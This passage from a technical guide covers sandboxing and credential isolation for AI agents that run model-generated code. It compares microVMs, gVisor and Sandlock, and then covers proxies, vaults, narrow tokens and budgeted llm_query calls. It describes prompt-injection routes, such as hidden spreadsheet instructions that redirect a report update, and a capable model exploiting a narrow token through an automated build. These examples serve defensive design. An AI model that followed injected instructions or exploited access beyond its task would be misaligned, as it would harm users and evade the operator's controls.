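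A microVM is a virtual machine without most of the emulated devices that an ordinary one provides. Firecracker, which runs the cloud service AWS Lambda, is the best-known example. The executor gets its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features keep that kernel separate from the host's. A flaw in the guest kernel does not directly compromise the host, but guest and host still share hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine. Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor, because much depends on that software and its device emulation.

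None of these mechanisms can correct a mistake about what to share. If the operator makes the company's whole file store visible inside a microVM, the script can read all of it without attacking anything.

### Start-up and running costs

Systems with stronger isolation usually take longer to start. *Nanvix* (2026) compares several systems by starting a small web server in each and measuring the time from the first request to the reply. Each system was started 1,000 times on a 20-core Intel Xeon server with 32 GiB of memory and Ubuntu 24.04. The last column gives the time for one exchange with a server that is already running.

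| Environment | Median start | 99th percentile | Median exchange once running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain process | 3.3 ms | 18.8 ms | 0.12 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 1,186 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker, booting Linux | 1,055 ms | 1,098 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | 84 ms | not reported |

The comparison used Firecracker 1.12.0 and a gVisor release from May 2025. It was meant to show the advantage of Nanvix, a new operating system that took 28 ms in the same test, but that aim matters less when comparing the established systems with each other. gVisor's median start time seems acceptable, but the slowest 1% of its starts took longer than a typical Firecracker boot.

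According to Anthropic's guide, Firecracker can boot in under 125 ms, far less than the 1,055 ms in the table. The two figures cover different intervals, and the longer one includes the network devices, the application and its first reply. Anthropic does not describe the conditions for the shorter one. Timing a complete request would show an operator how long the analyst will wait.

An operator can copy an ordinary process that has already started, and the copy is ready almost at once. This shortcut isn't available for microVMs because, as *Aquifer* explains, each new one needs its own virtual processors, network interface and disks. The practical alternative is to restore a saved machine from a snapshot, which is why snapshots matter so much for microVMs.

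The analyst's script must also load its packages, which can take longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured import times for three large Python packages, including pandas and the machine-learning library PyTorch. Importing one from disk took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds. Compiling the packages ahead of time cut this to 1.00 to 2.80 seconds, and restoring a snapshot taken after the import took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. When the host first had to download a container image with all three packages over a 1 Gbit/s link, the script waited 17.4 seconds, including 15 seconds for fetching and unpacking the packages' part of the image.

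A snapshot with every package would be slow to restore. In tests with 50 snapshots, Sivaraman and colleagues found that the restore time grew roughly in line with size:

restore time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × size in megabytes

Any package that the script needs and the snapshot lacks adds its own import time. A 32 MB snapshot with pandas, NumPy, scikit-learn and Matplotlib should therefore take about 0.42 seconds, and a script that also needs the charting library seaborn would take about 0.3 seconds more. The operator cannot always choose the right snapshot from the first script, because the agent imported new packages later in 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions studied in the Readie paper. The Readie system keeps a set of small snapshots and picks the one with the lowest expected total time for each script. The paper reports start-up times 3 to 22 times shorter than with existing approaches that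 use the same storage.

Executors can also inherit data and keys through a snapshot, because every executor restored from it starts with the same memory. The operator should take the snapshot before any user's data or key enters the process.

Once the code is running, gVisor's overhead depends on what the code does. Anthropic estimates that gVisor adds almost nothing to pure computation, makes simple system calls about twice as slow, and can make programs that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower. Importing a large Python package opens many small files, so it may slow down more than the calculation that follows. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on securing agents in healthcare, gives gVisor's overhead as 2 to 5 ms for each new TCP connection and 20% to 40% for reading files in sequence. Both are small compared with a model call, which the paper puts at 500 to 3,000 ms.

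*Airlock* (2026) reports that its sandbox raised the average time the agent OpenClaw spent on local work from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task, or 33%. Total time per task rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because model calls accounted for more than 70% of it. The average overhead per tool call was 23%, ranging from zero for disk-heavy tasks to 39% for network-heavy ones. The overall slowdown would be greater for a service that runs long computations between few model calls.

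### Fixed rules and run-time decisions in Sandlock

Wang and Zheng described Sandlock in May 2026. They designed it for a developer's machine, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. They wanted to avoid a container's start-up time and still control details that Landlock and seccomp filters cannot check. Sandlock makes each decision at the earliest point where the system can do so reliably.

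The supervisor can fix some limits before the analyst's script starts, based on which directories the script may read, where it may write, which TCP ports it may use and which system calls it never needs. Sandlock turns these limits into Landlock rules and a seccomp filter, which the kernel enforces without involving the supervisor.

Other decisions have to wait until the script runs because they depend on values it produces, such as the address of a connection, the arguments of a new command or the path in a web request. For these, Sandlock uses seccomp user notification, in which the kernel suspends a system call and lets the supervisor decide whether to allow it. Ordinary reads and calculations skip this check, so it doesn't slow them down. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation.

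The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run. For example, after an agent installs a package, a callback function in the host program can recognise when the package's test program starts and withdraw network access for the rest of the run. The protection comes from withdrawing access, and Wang and Zheng treat the program's name only as a signal, since hostile code can rename or rewrite a tool.

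### Following one connect call

Suppose the supervisor lets the analyst's script reach only the exchange-rate broker. The script passes `connect` a socket, which is its end of the future connection, and the memory location where it stored the broker's address. Sandlock then handles the call as follows.

1. The seccomp filter recognises the call. The kernel suspends the thread that made it and notifies the supervisor.
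2. The supervisor copies the address from the script's memory into its own. It asks the kernel whether the same call is still waiting, because the script may have ended or abandoned the call in the meantime.
3. The supervisor compares its copy with the allowlist. Sandlock looked up the permitted host names once, at the start, and fixed the addresses it found.
4. If the address is on the list, the supervisor obtains a duplicate of the script's socket and makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address.
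5. The supervisor reports the result to the kernel, which returns it to the script as the outcome of the original call. Both processes refer to the same socket, so the script can now use the connection.

Sandlock never lets the script's original call continue after the supervisor checks the address, so the address it checked is always the address it uses. Letting the call continue would be simpler, but the kernel would then read the address again from the script's memory. Another thread of the script can change that memory while the first thread waits, so the kernel might connect to an address that the supervisor never checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. A faster supervisor would leave less time for the change, but the change could still happen.

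Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns against using the notification mechanism to implement a security policy, because of this race. The warning chiefly concerns supervisors that approve a call and let it continue. Sandlock instead performs `connect` on the executor's behalf, which is the mechanism's stated purpose. Where a supervisor does let a call continue, the manual requires a second barrier to stop it if it is unsafe. The original filter must also prevent the executor from installing another filter that would take precedence over the notification.

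The supervisor cannot take over every call. When the script starts another program, the kernel has to replace the script's own process, so the original call must continue. To let the host program inspect the arguments first, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could change them, then reads them before letting the call proceed. It does this through ptrace, and if the machine's Yama setting forbids that, Sandlock refuses to start the program. An operator who chooses the strictest Yama setting to protect the supervisor may therefore have to give up this inspection.

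Sandlock avoids the race on file paths by leaving file access checks to Landlock, which checks the file that the kernel actually opens. The callback never receives a path, so it can't base a decision on one.

### How much the Sandlock tests show

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on one laptop-class computer with a six-core AMD processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. They call the evaluation preliminary, and nobody independent took part. Over 20 runs, a command that only prints a line took a median of about 5 ms longer in Sandlock than without a sandbox. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. At those rates, two hundred short commands would take a little over a second in Sandlock and nearly a minute if each started its own Docker container.

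The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 outside it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, Redis reached about 76% of its speed outside a sandbox. This test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so it mainly measures performance when the kernel allows or blocks operations on its own.

To measure the supervised path, Wang and Zheng sent 256-byte messages back and forth between two sandboxed programs. Mediation raised the median round trip by about 35 microseconds, from 20 to 55, and the 99th percentile from 33 to 114. A script that exchanged a thousand such messages with the broker would take about 35 ms longer. The delay could matter to a program that makes very many small requests to a database on the same machine.

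Ten further checks covered the restrictions. Sandlock allowed reads and writes inside the permitted directories and blocked them elsewhere. It allowed a connection to a listed host and refused one to an unlisted host. It let one stage read a private directory and denied access to another stage that had no right to it. It also enforced limits on processes and memory. All ten results matched the policy, which is good evidence that the rules work as configured. However, the checks were fixed cases, and a skilled attacker would look for cases they didn't cover.

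Sandlock's memory limits are weaker than a container's. Its supervisor counts only the memory that a program requests through certain system calls, so it misses some growth. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for trusted code with a bug, but recommend cgroups, the kernel's own resource controls, against code that tries to exhaust memory. For hostile code from many customers on one machine, they recommend a microVM. A developer who runs an agent on personal files has less need for one. Python, Node and common build tools ran in Sandlock without changes once they had access to their temporary directories.

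### Pipelines with separate limits

If the analyst's script must also send its results to a reporting service, a single sandbox has to give it both the orders and a way to send data out. To avoid this, Wang and Zheng split the task into stages. In Sandlock, each stage has its own restrictions, and one-way channels called pipes carry bytes from one stage to the next.

In the analyst's case, the first stage could read the spreadsheet, calculate totals by region and write them to the pipe, but it would have no network access. The second stage could reach the reporting service but could not open the spreadsheet, so it would receive only the data sent through the pipe. If a malicious package took over the second stage, it could leak the regional totals but not the individual orders. The kernel enforces these limits whatever code the model writes for either stage.

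Sandlock restricts what each stage can do but does not examine what a stage writes into the pipe. A compromised first stage could write out every order instead of the totals, and the second stage might forward them all. The first stage could also write text that a model in a later stage would take as an instruction. The supervisor could reduce the first danger by accepting only a short table of known region names with one number each, but a hostile stage could still supply false numbers or encode other information in them.

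The developer also has to divide the task sensibly. Sandlock enforces whatever division the developer chooses, and it cannot check whether the stage with network access needed the customers' names.

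## Which process should hold the credentials?

The stage that sends the analyst's regional totals to the reporting service has to show that it's allowed to, usually with a key. If the supervisor puts the key in that stage's environment, a malicious package running there can copy it. Restrictions on files and system calls don't prevent this, because the stage needs to read the key to do its job.

A credential is a secret that a service accepts as proof of permission. Systems that run model-generated code use three kinds.

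| Credential | What a thief could do with it | Process that needs to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider credential | Make model calls at the operator's expense and, with a broad key, start new agent sessions | The agent loop, or a proxy that acts for it |
| Key to a third-party service | Anything the service lets the key's owner do, such as reading orders or changing source code | The broker |
| Credential that identifies the executor | Pose as the executor, receive its work and return false results | The executor, or the worker that runs its commands |

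Someone who steals a provider credential can do more than run up a bill for model calls. Applications on Anthropic's platform can store their users' keys for outside services in vaults. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, anyone with an API key for a workspace can attach that workspace's vaults to a new session. A thief could therefore start an agent that acts in users' Slack accounts, for example. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes an application key with separate permissions for sessions, model calls and vaults, so an application that doesn't manage vaults can use a key without the vault permissions.

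The analyst's script never calls a model, so it doesn't need the provider credential. (Generated code that does call a model needs a further arrangement.) A loop inside the sandbox does need to use the credential, but it doesn't have to hold it. Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and its *Secrets* describes a store outside the sandbox for the agents' keys to Anthropic, OpenAI and other providers.

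The damage a thief could do with a stolen third-party key depends on the service. They could use up the company's quota with the exchange-rate key, or might change its software with a GitHub token. The executor needs the results of requests to these services, but only the broker needs the keys.

The supervisor can recognise an executor on the same machine by the private channel between them, but a remote executor has to present a credential. In Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes, the worker presents an environment key, which lets it collect jobs from one queue and submit results to the sessions those jobs belong to. If many users share the queue, anyone who steals the key could interfere with all their sessions. Anthropic therefore advises customers who run untrusted code to consider a separate workspace and environment for each group of users that should not trust the others.

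### Offering the operation instead of the key

Under privilege separation, the supervisor should perform operations that need a credential on the executor's behalf, without handing over the credential itself. This rule applies to all three kinds of credential. OpenSSH's monitor follows it by giving out signatures but never the signing key. Provos and colleagues treated the rule as a matter of interface design because an attacker who controls the child process can send any request the interface contains, so no request should export the key.

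For the analyst's script, the operation is fetching today's rates for a given set of currencies. A broker that offers only this operation has few inputs to check, but it also needs code to build the request and read the service's response, and the operator has to maintain that code for every service. The four methods below differ largely in how much of this work they avoid and how much control they give up in exchange.

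### A proxy that adds the authorisation header

Many web services expect a key in the authorisation header, a line near the start of an HTTP request. A proxy outside the executor can add that line.

1. The operator stores the key in the proxy, together with the host it is for.
2. The script sends its request to the proxy without a key.
3. The proxy checks the destination against its allowlist.
4. The proxy adds the header and forwards the request.
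5. The service replies, and the proxy passes the reply to the script.

ZenML's *Credential Proxy* demonstrates this with a small test service standing in for a company wiki. Code in the sandbox requests a page without a token, the proxy adds a header and logs the addition, and the wiki's log shows that the request arrived with a valid token.

Encryption complicates the fourth step because most services use HTTPS, and a proxy that only relays an encrypted connection cannot add anything to the request inside it. Anthropic describes a proxy that decrypts the traffic, changes it and encrypts it again. The executor must then trust a certificate that the operator installs, and programs that ignore the usual proxy settings need extra work. The alternative is a custom tool that makes the whole request from outside the sandbox. This avoids decrypting traffic, but somebody has to write the tool, whereas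 the decrypting proxy works with any service that uses HTTP.

If the script has already set an authorisation header, the proxy should replace it. Ubl and Arora describe this as a defence against credential substitution. Otherwise, a hostile script could present an attacker's key to a permitted service and upload the orders to the attacker's account there. The allowlist would not stop the upload, because the destination is permitted.

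Adding a key can also give sessions new network access. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic's proxy attaches a stored key to requests for the hosts that the user lists with it. Sessions can connect to those hosts even if the environment's network setting would otherwise block them. A key added for one task also gives later tasks this access, because every session in that environment can use the key, whoever started the session, until someone deletes it.

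### A placeholder that the proxy replaces

Some programs won't run unless they find a key. GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, checks for a token before it sends anything, so a proxy that adds the token later doesn't help. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes a solution for agents on Google's Gemini API.

1. The agent sets the token variable in the sandbox to a dummy value.
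2. `gh` finds the dummy, accepts it and puts it in the authorisation header.
3. The proxy recognises a request to GitHub and replaces the dummy with the real token.
4. GitHub receives an ordinary authenticated request.

If the analyst's script used this method for exchange rates, its request would change as follows.

```
Before: the request as it leaves the executor
  GET /latest?base=EUR&currencies=USD,GBP
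  Host: rates.example
  Authorization: Bearer placeholder

After: the request as it leaves the broker
  GET /latest?base=EUR&currencies=USD,GBP
  Host: rates.example
  Authorization: Bearer (the real key)
```

Only the last line differs. If the script prints its environment or sends the placeholder to a stranger, the stranger gets a worthless word.

Anthropic offers the same method for command-line programs in Managed Agents, where its proxy attaches the real key only to requests to domains the customer has approved for that key. Anthropic says that when a customer changes the key, running sessions use the new one on their next call. Other systems may take longer to switch to a new key. Docker can fetch keys from the password manager 1Password, but by default it caches each one for 55 minutes. An operator who replaces a stolen key should therefore either turn the cache off or assume that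 the sandbox's requests may carry the old key for most of an hour.

This method works only if the program sends its key unchanged in an HTTP request. Some services instead require a signature calculated from the key. A program that holds only a placeholder would calculate the wrong signature, and the service would reject it, so the broker has to do the signing, much as OpenSSH's monitor does.

### A vault that the broker searches by session

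A single key in a proxy works when everyone in the company shares one account for a service. If each user has a separate account, the broker must also pick the right key. For example, if the analyst wants the agent to post its table in Slack, the broker must pick the analyst's Slack key. Anthropic's vaults do this for tools that the model calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside services.

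1. The application stores the analyst's Slack token in a vault, tied to the address of one MCP server.
2. It names the vault when it creates the analyst's session.
3. The model asks to post the table, and the loop sends the call to a tool proxy with a token that identifies the session.
4. The proxy finds the session's vault and looks for a credential whose stored address matches the server's.
5. The proxy calls the server with that credential and returns the result.

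This is one of the two patterns in Anthropic's account of how it separated the loop from the container. The proxy uses the session token to determine whose key to use, so the model doesn't have to name the analyst and cannot name a colleague instead. If the application attaches the wrong vault in the second step, the proxy will use the wrong key.

Anthropic never returns the stored key through the API, even to the application that supplied it. Nobody can change the server address on an existing credential either, so an attacker with access to the vault's settings cannot redirect a Slack token by editing that address. OpenAI likewise ties each token in its vaults to a server address.

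When an operator divides a task among several agents, the session's vaults cover all of them, and any agent whose definition lists the Slack server can use the analyst's token. To keep an agent that reads untrusted text away from Slack, the operator has to leave the server out of that agent's definition.

### A narrow token inside the executor

In the remaining method, the executor holds a real credential with limited rights.

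1. Before the run, the supervisor asks the service for a token that permits only the necessary operations, on one resource, for a short time.
2. The supervisor puts the token in the executor's environment.
3. The script calls the service directly, and the service enforces the limits.
4. The supervisor cancels the token when the run ends. If that fails, the token expires on its own.

Giving the credentials to the executor is easy to set up, and it works with programs that calculate signatures or don't use HTTP. But it does not follow the rule from OpenSSH, because the model-generated code can copy any credentials the executor holds.

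A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful, but hostile code can use the token within a second of reading it. A token that works only from one executor gives better protection. Pluto Security (2026) found such a token in Anthropic's hosted sandboxes, where any process could read it but the network proxy rejected it when it came from another container.

The service must also offer sufficiently narrow permissions. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* lists the same GitHub permission, `repo`, for cloning a private repository and for proposing changes to it. A token with that permission can write to the repository even if the task only needs to read it. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can grant read access without write access.

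In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the Git program inside the virtual machine sends a scoped credential to a GitHub proxy. Anthropic explains that the proxy verifies this credential and replaces it with the user's real GitHub token. Code in the virtual machine could copy the scoped credential, but that would not give it the real token.

### Does the Git remote leave a token in the sandbox?

Anthropic's other pattern, described in its April post, is for source code. When Managed Agents sets up a sandbox, it uses the repository's access token to clone the code, then configures the local Git remote to use the token. A remote is an entry in a repository's configuration that gives the address Git sends changes to. Commands inside the sandbox can then pull and push without the agent ever handling the token.

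Taken literally, this would leave the token in the sandbox. Git stores a remote's address as plain text in a file that any program with access to the repository can read, so if the address contained the token, the analyst's script could read it, even though the model never saw it. Yet Anthropic introduces both patterns as ways to keep tokens out of reach of the sandbox where generated code runs. Both statements can be true if the remote leads to a proxy that adds the token outside the sandbox, but the post does not describe such a proxy for Git.

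In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, hi120ki interprets the post to mean that Anthropic embeds the token in the local remote, but still concludes that code in the sandbox cannot access any credential. Anthropic's current guide to GitHub access explains that customers can replace a repository's token during a session and that the API never returns the token, but it does not specify where the token is while the session runs.

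A reference file titled *Managed Agents* states that the token never enters the container, and that a Git proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after each request leaves the sandbox. The file reads like a copy of Anthropic's own instructions for coding agents, but it comes from a third-party software package, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from the company. Anthropic does state that in Claude Code, GitHub credentials never enter a session's virtual machine and a proxy attaches them on the server. This is only indirect support, because Claude Code and Managed Agents are separate products and may handle Git differently.

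Managed Agents most likely keeps the token outside now, but it is unclear whether it already did in April. An operator who builds something similar can avoid the question by pointing the remote at a proxy and checking that the address contains no token. The operator should also check every file the executor can see for credentials, since old keys often remain in configuration files.

### OpenAI's environment key

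OpenAI explicitly addresses the case of a key that generated code can read. When a customer supplies the sandbox for OpenAI's Agents API, the program that connects the sandbox to OpenAI needs a credential to prove which customer it belongs to.

OpenAI tells customers to create a separate environment key that can only connect an environment, with all other permissions set to "None". The customer's application keeps the main API key and passes the environment key into the sandbox in a variable named `CODEX_API_KEY`. OpenAI warns that generated code can read this variable, but the code cannot use the key to start a session, call a model or open a vault.

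Someone who steals the key might still be able to connect a false executor, receive commands meant for the real one and return invented results. This adds little risk for the session that leaked the key, because hostile code in the real executor can already see the commands and forge the output. The greater risk is to other sessions. The key must belong to the same organisation, project and account as the session it serves, which suggests that one key can connect environments for any session under that account. OpenAI gives each session its own environment ID, which the thief would presumably also need. An operator with several customers could reduce the risk further by giving each customer a separate project and key.

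### The disagreement over narrow keys

OpenAI's design seems to rely on a narrow token, an approach Anthropic argued against when it moved the loop out of the container. Such a token is safe only if the operator has guessed correctly what a model cannot do with it. For example, a token may only allow pushing code to one repository, but the push may start an automated build that has its own keys, and the pushed code may be able to use them. A capable model might find this route even if the operator never considered it.

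The environment key is easier to judge because connecting an environment is a single operation, and an operator can work out most of its consequences in advance. Anthropic's argument is strongest for services with many functions that trigger one another. It is weaker against a key limited to one function, if the service enforces that limit correctly.

Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes rely on a narrow key. In the simplest set-up, customers put the environment key on the machine that runs the agent's commands and keep the main API key off it. *Claude Managed Agents*, a guide from the sandbox provider Sprites, describes the environment key as the only credential that the program in its sandbox needs. Anthropic also has a narrower option, in which each job can carry a secret for its own session that the worker uses instead of the environment key. Access to the agent's stored memory requires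 this session secret.

For third-party credentials, OpenAI recommends a broker instead of relying on narrow keys, and it warns that a secrets manager offers no protection if the operator then copies the secret into the environment. In practice, both companies try to keep powerful keys outside and accept a narrow one inside. A remote executor needs a credential to identify itself, and hiding that credential from generated code requires another boundary between the program that connects and the code it runs.

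Customers still need a plan for theft, even when a key grants only narrow access. Anthropic checks on every request whether the customer has revoked the environment key, so a revoked key fails on its next use. But Anthropic cautions that it may notice unusual activity without knowing that a key has leaked, so the customer has to discover the leak or replace the key often enough to limit the harm from one.

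### Theft and misuse

A broker prevents theft much more reliably than misuse. A thief who has copied a key can use it from any computer, for anything the key permits, until someone revokes it, and the broker can't record or block that use. Hostile code that must use the broker can make only the requests the broker accepts, and only while its session is running. The operator also has a record of each request and can stop them all by ending the session.

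Those are large advantages, but the broker still carries out harmful requests that fall within these limits. If its database key can delete tables and its rules allow deletions, the analyst's script can delete the orders without learning the key. Anthropic raises a related problem with broad credentials for permitted websites. The executor might send data out through such a site or make the site contact other systems for it.

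Norm Hardy gave the classic account of this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

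A broker is in the same position as the compiler whenever the executor chooses the target of a request. Suppose the broker's key to the reporting service can update every department's report. If the script sends a department name along with its totals, an instruction hidden in the spreadsheet could make the script name the finance department. The broker would then overwrite a report that the analyst isn't allowed to change.

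Hardy's own remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. A customer who had to give the compiler a capability for the output file could not have given it one for the billing file. Similarly, OpenSSH's monitor opens the terminal and passes the child the open descriptor. Provos and colleagues say that such descriptors are ordinarily the only capabilities a Unix process has. For the analyst, the supervisor could open one report when the session starts and give the script a handle that works only for that report, so the script would not have to supply a department name, which it might get wrong.

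### Testing the remedies

Brokers can also limit misuse through narrower operations, argument checks, quotas and human approval. Each of these fails in a different way.

Claude Code's GitHub proxy shows the benefits and drawbacks of allowing only a narrow set of operations. Anthropic limits GitHub API requests to the repositories attached to the session. The proxy also rejects attempts to delete a branch (a separate line of work in a repository) or to push anything other than a branch. It does not restrict which branch a push can update, so a hostile script might alter the main version of the software unless the owner has set protection rules on GitHub. The proxy also blocks GitHub's GraphQL interface, where a single address accepts many kinds of query. As a result, ordinary commands such as `gh pr` don't work, and GitHub features available only through GraphQL can't be used.

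A vault provides much less of this control because it ties a credential to a server rather than to an operation. The Slack token in Anthropic's example can read channels and write messages. If the analyst only needs to post one table, the tool server or the token itself has to impose that limit.

Argument checks work well when correct values follow a rule the broker can test. It can require that currencies be three-letter codes and refuse a list of more than thirty. Where possible, it should compare a request with facts it has recorded itself. For example, when a login involves a challenge and a response, OpenSSH's monitor stores the challenge it created and checks the response against it. Free text is harder to check because a commentary field in the report may contain a useful sentence or a hundred customer addresses, and both can have the right length and format.

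Quotas limit the damage a script can do by repeating a request. If the exchange-rate service charges one cent per request and a hostile script sends fifty a second, a ten-minute run costs $300. A quota of twenty requests per run limits the cost to 20 cents. OpenSSH sets a quota of one for some of the child's requests. A quota does not help when a single request can do all the damage, as with a deletion or a message to every customer.

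Human approval suits those rare, consequential requests, but only if the analyst approves the request itself. Claude Code's permission rules can require the user's approval before a tool call runs. If the analyst approves a command that starts a script, that approval covers everything the script then sends through a proxy. To get approval for a single request, the broker has to hold it, show the analyst its destination and contents, and, once it is approved, send exactly what the analyst saw. The script must not be able to change the request in the meantime.

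Even then, the analyst may approve a harmful request, because hostile text can supply a plausible reason for it. People who answer approval requests all day are also likely to stop reading them. The broker could fetch exchange rates without asking and stop for approval only once, before the finished report leaves the company.

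## How can generated code call a model or a tool without holding a key?

The analyst might next ask which regions complain most about late deliveries. A model has to read the spreadsheet's comment column to answer this, because a search for the word "late" would miss a customer who wrote "still waiting after three weeks". With 10,000 orders, the comments may not all fit into one prompt. The generated script could instead send them to a model one at a time as it runs, but those calls need the provider credential, which is kept outside the executor.

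A program that combines many tool calls has the same problem. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees kept to their budgets. If the model requests each lookup through the agent loop, it needs 20 round trips, and thousands of expense lines enter its context window. A script can make all 20 lookups and print only the names of those who overspent.

Both scripts need a call-back channel, through which the executor requests an operation from the supervisor and gets the result while the program is still running. The exchange-rate broker is a simple case, with one operation and few inputs. A model call accepts any text and can cost much more, so the supervisor needs more rules for it.

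### Which process makes the authenticated call?

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method for handling prompts too long for a model to read at once. The system stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and at first gives the model only a short description, such as the prompt's length and opening words. The model writes code to inspect and split the text, and that code can call a model on any piece through a function, `llm_query`. The answers stay in variables, and the model sees only a shortened version of what the code prints. Because the code can call `llm_query` in a loop, it can make thousands of calls, compared with the few an agent could make if it had to write out each one itself.

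The open-source library RLM has several modes, not all of which protect the key. The application gives the key to the library on the host, where a component called the LM Handler makes the model calls. In the default mode, generated code runs in the same process and shares its memory, so it may be able to read the key even though `llm_query` never returns it. The library's maintainers advise against using this mode in production. RLM's *DockerREPL* describes a mode that runs the code in a container, which never needs the key because `llm_query` sends each request to a proxy on the host, and the proxy passes it to the LM Handler.

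Cloudflare's *Code Mode* (2025), by Varda and Pai, applies a similar idea to tools. Cloudflare's library uses the tool descriptions on an MCP server to generate TypeScript functions, and the model writes one program that calls them. The program runs in an isolate, a separate instance of a JavaScript engine that starts in a few milliseconds and has no direct internet access. Each call goes to a supervisor on the agent loop's side, which holds the access tokens and adds them to the request for the MCP server. Varda and Pai prefer this to filtering network traffic because the functions define exactly what the program may do, while a model has to guess what a filter will block.

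In Anthropic's version, Claude writes Python that runs in a container Anthropic manages, while the customer's application runs the tools. The code pauses when it calls a tool, and Anthropic's API sends the application the tool's name, inputs and an identifier. If the tool queries a database, the application runs the query with its own password and returns the rows. The code then continues, and the rows stay out of the model's context unless the code prints them.

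| System | Where the generated code runs | What makes the authenticated call |
|---|---|---|
| RLM, default mode | The library's own process | The same process |
| RLM, Docker mode | A container | The LM Handler on the host |
| Code Mode | An isolate | The supervisor on the agent loop's side |
| Programmatic tool calling | A container that Anthropic manages | The customer's application |

### One call from start to finish

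Suppose the analyst's script contains this line:

```
answer = llm_query("Is this a complaint about lateness? " + comment)
```

1. The script calls `llm_query` like any other function. The function is a stub, a few lines of code that send a message and wait for the answer.
2. The stub sends the supervisor a message with an identifier, such as `{"id": 17, "operation": "llm_query", "prompt": "..."}`.
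3. The supervisor works out from the channel which run sent the message. It checks the operation, the prompt's length and the remaining budget.
4. The supervisor chooses the model and the account, adds the provider credential and makes the call.
5. It sends the answer back under the same identifier, for example `{"id": 17, "value": "yes"}`. If it refused the request or the call failed, it sends an error instead.
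6. The stub returns "yes" to the script or raises an exception, which the script can handle like any other Python error.

The identifier lets the stub match responses to requests when several calls are in progress at once. The supervisor should not use it to decide whether a call is allowed, because the executor can put any number there.

According to *AGENTS.md*, a contributor guide for the RLM library, each message on a direct connection is a four-byte length followed by the request as JSON text. Four bytes can encode a length of up to about 4 GB, so a supervisor should check the length against a much smaller maximum before allocating memory.

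Cloud sandboxes cannot connect directly to the host's server, so the library runs a small server inside the sandbox. RLM calls this server a broker, although it holds no credential and only passes messages on. The stub leaves its request with the broker and waits. The host looks for requests every 100 milliseconds, makes the model call and posts the answer. Waiting for the host to look adds about 50 milliseconds to an average call, or 25 seconds to 500 calls made one after another. Generated code may be able to tamper with the broker, so the host has to check every request it collects there.

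The model's answer deserves no more trust than the comment it read. A customer could write a comment that gets the model to answer "no" or to return code. Anthropic warns that tool results arrive as strings and that a program that runs them as code is open to injection. For the analyst's question, the supervisor could offer an operation that returns only "yes", "no" or "unclear". A model that answers a plain `llm_query` has no tools, so an instruction hidden in one comment can spoil that comment's label but cannot make the model take an action.

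### What the executor may not choose

The script chooses the text of its question. The supervisor should fix the other terms of the call before the run starts.

| Fixed by the supervisor | What hostile code could do if it chose |
|---|---|
| Model | Pick one that costs ten times as much |
| Endpoint | Have the supervisor send the key to an attacker's server |
| Account | Charge its calls to another customer |
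| Permitted tools | Use a tool the task does not need, such as one that deletes records |
| Call depth | Start programs that keep starting further programs |
| Rate | Use up the company's quota, so that other users' requests fail |
| Total spend | Run up an unlimited bill |

Existing libraries do not fix all of these by default. In RLM's *REPL Environments*, `llm_query` lets the program name a model through an optional argument, so a supervisor should refuse any name that isn't on a short list. Anthropic lets the customer mark which tools Claude may call from code, but describes this setting as guiding Claude, so the application should still check each request it receives.

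A permitted tool can also bypass other restrictions. Varda and Pai describe their sandbox as totally isolated from the internet except through its tools. One of the four tools in their example fetches any web address the program supplies. A hostile script could put a customer's order into the address, and the tool would send it out. The supervisor can leave such a tool off the allowlist or restrict it to particular hosts.

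A depth limit caps how many levels of programs can start one another. In RLM at depth 1, the script can ask a model a question. At depth 2, it can also call `rlm_query`, which gives a model its own Python session, and the code written there can make further calls. When a program reaches the maximum depth, RLM treats `rlm_query` as a plain `llm_query`, so the program gets a simpler answer instead of an error. If every program makes 20 calls, three levels produce 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 calls. The supervisor should record which run started which and count the levels itself. According to the documentation for OpenEnv, which provides a similar Python environment, OpenEnv, RLM and DSPy (a library for building programs around language models) all place recursion in a controller outside the executor.

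### A budget for 10,000 comments

Suppose the script sends one comment per call, each call uses 1,500 tokens including the instructions, and the model costs $2 per million tokens.

```
No cap:         10,000 calls × 1,500 tokens = 15,000,000 tokens = $30.00
500-call cap:      500 calls × 1,500 tokens =    750,000 tokens =  $1.50
```

The prices are illustrative, and real providers usually charge more for output than for input. The cap stops the script after 5% of the comments, so the analyst needs to know that the answer is incomplete.

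A cap on calls may not limit the bill, because a script can put more text in each call. If it puts 20 comments in each prompt, it can cover all 10,000 in 500 calls of up to 30,000 tokens, and the bill is again as much as $30. Grouping questions this way is sensible programming, and Zhang, Kraska and Khattab had to tell one model, Qwen3-Coder, to do it because it otherwise made thousands of calls for basic tasks. The supervisor therefore needs a limit on tokens or money as well as on calls.

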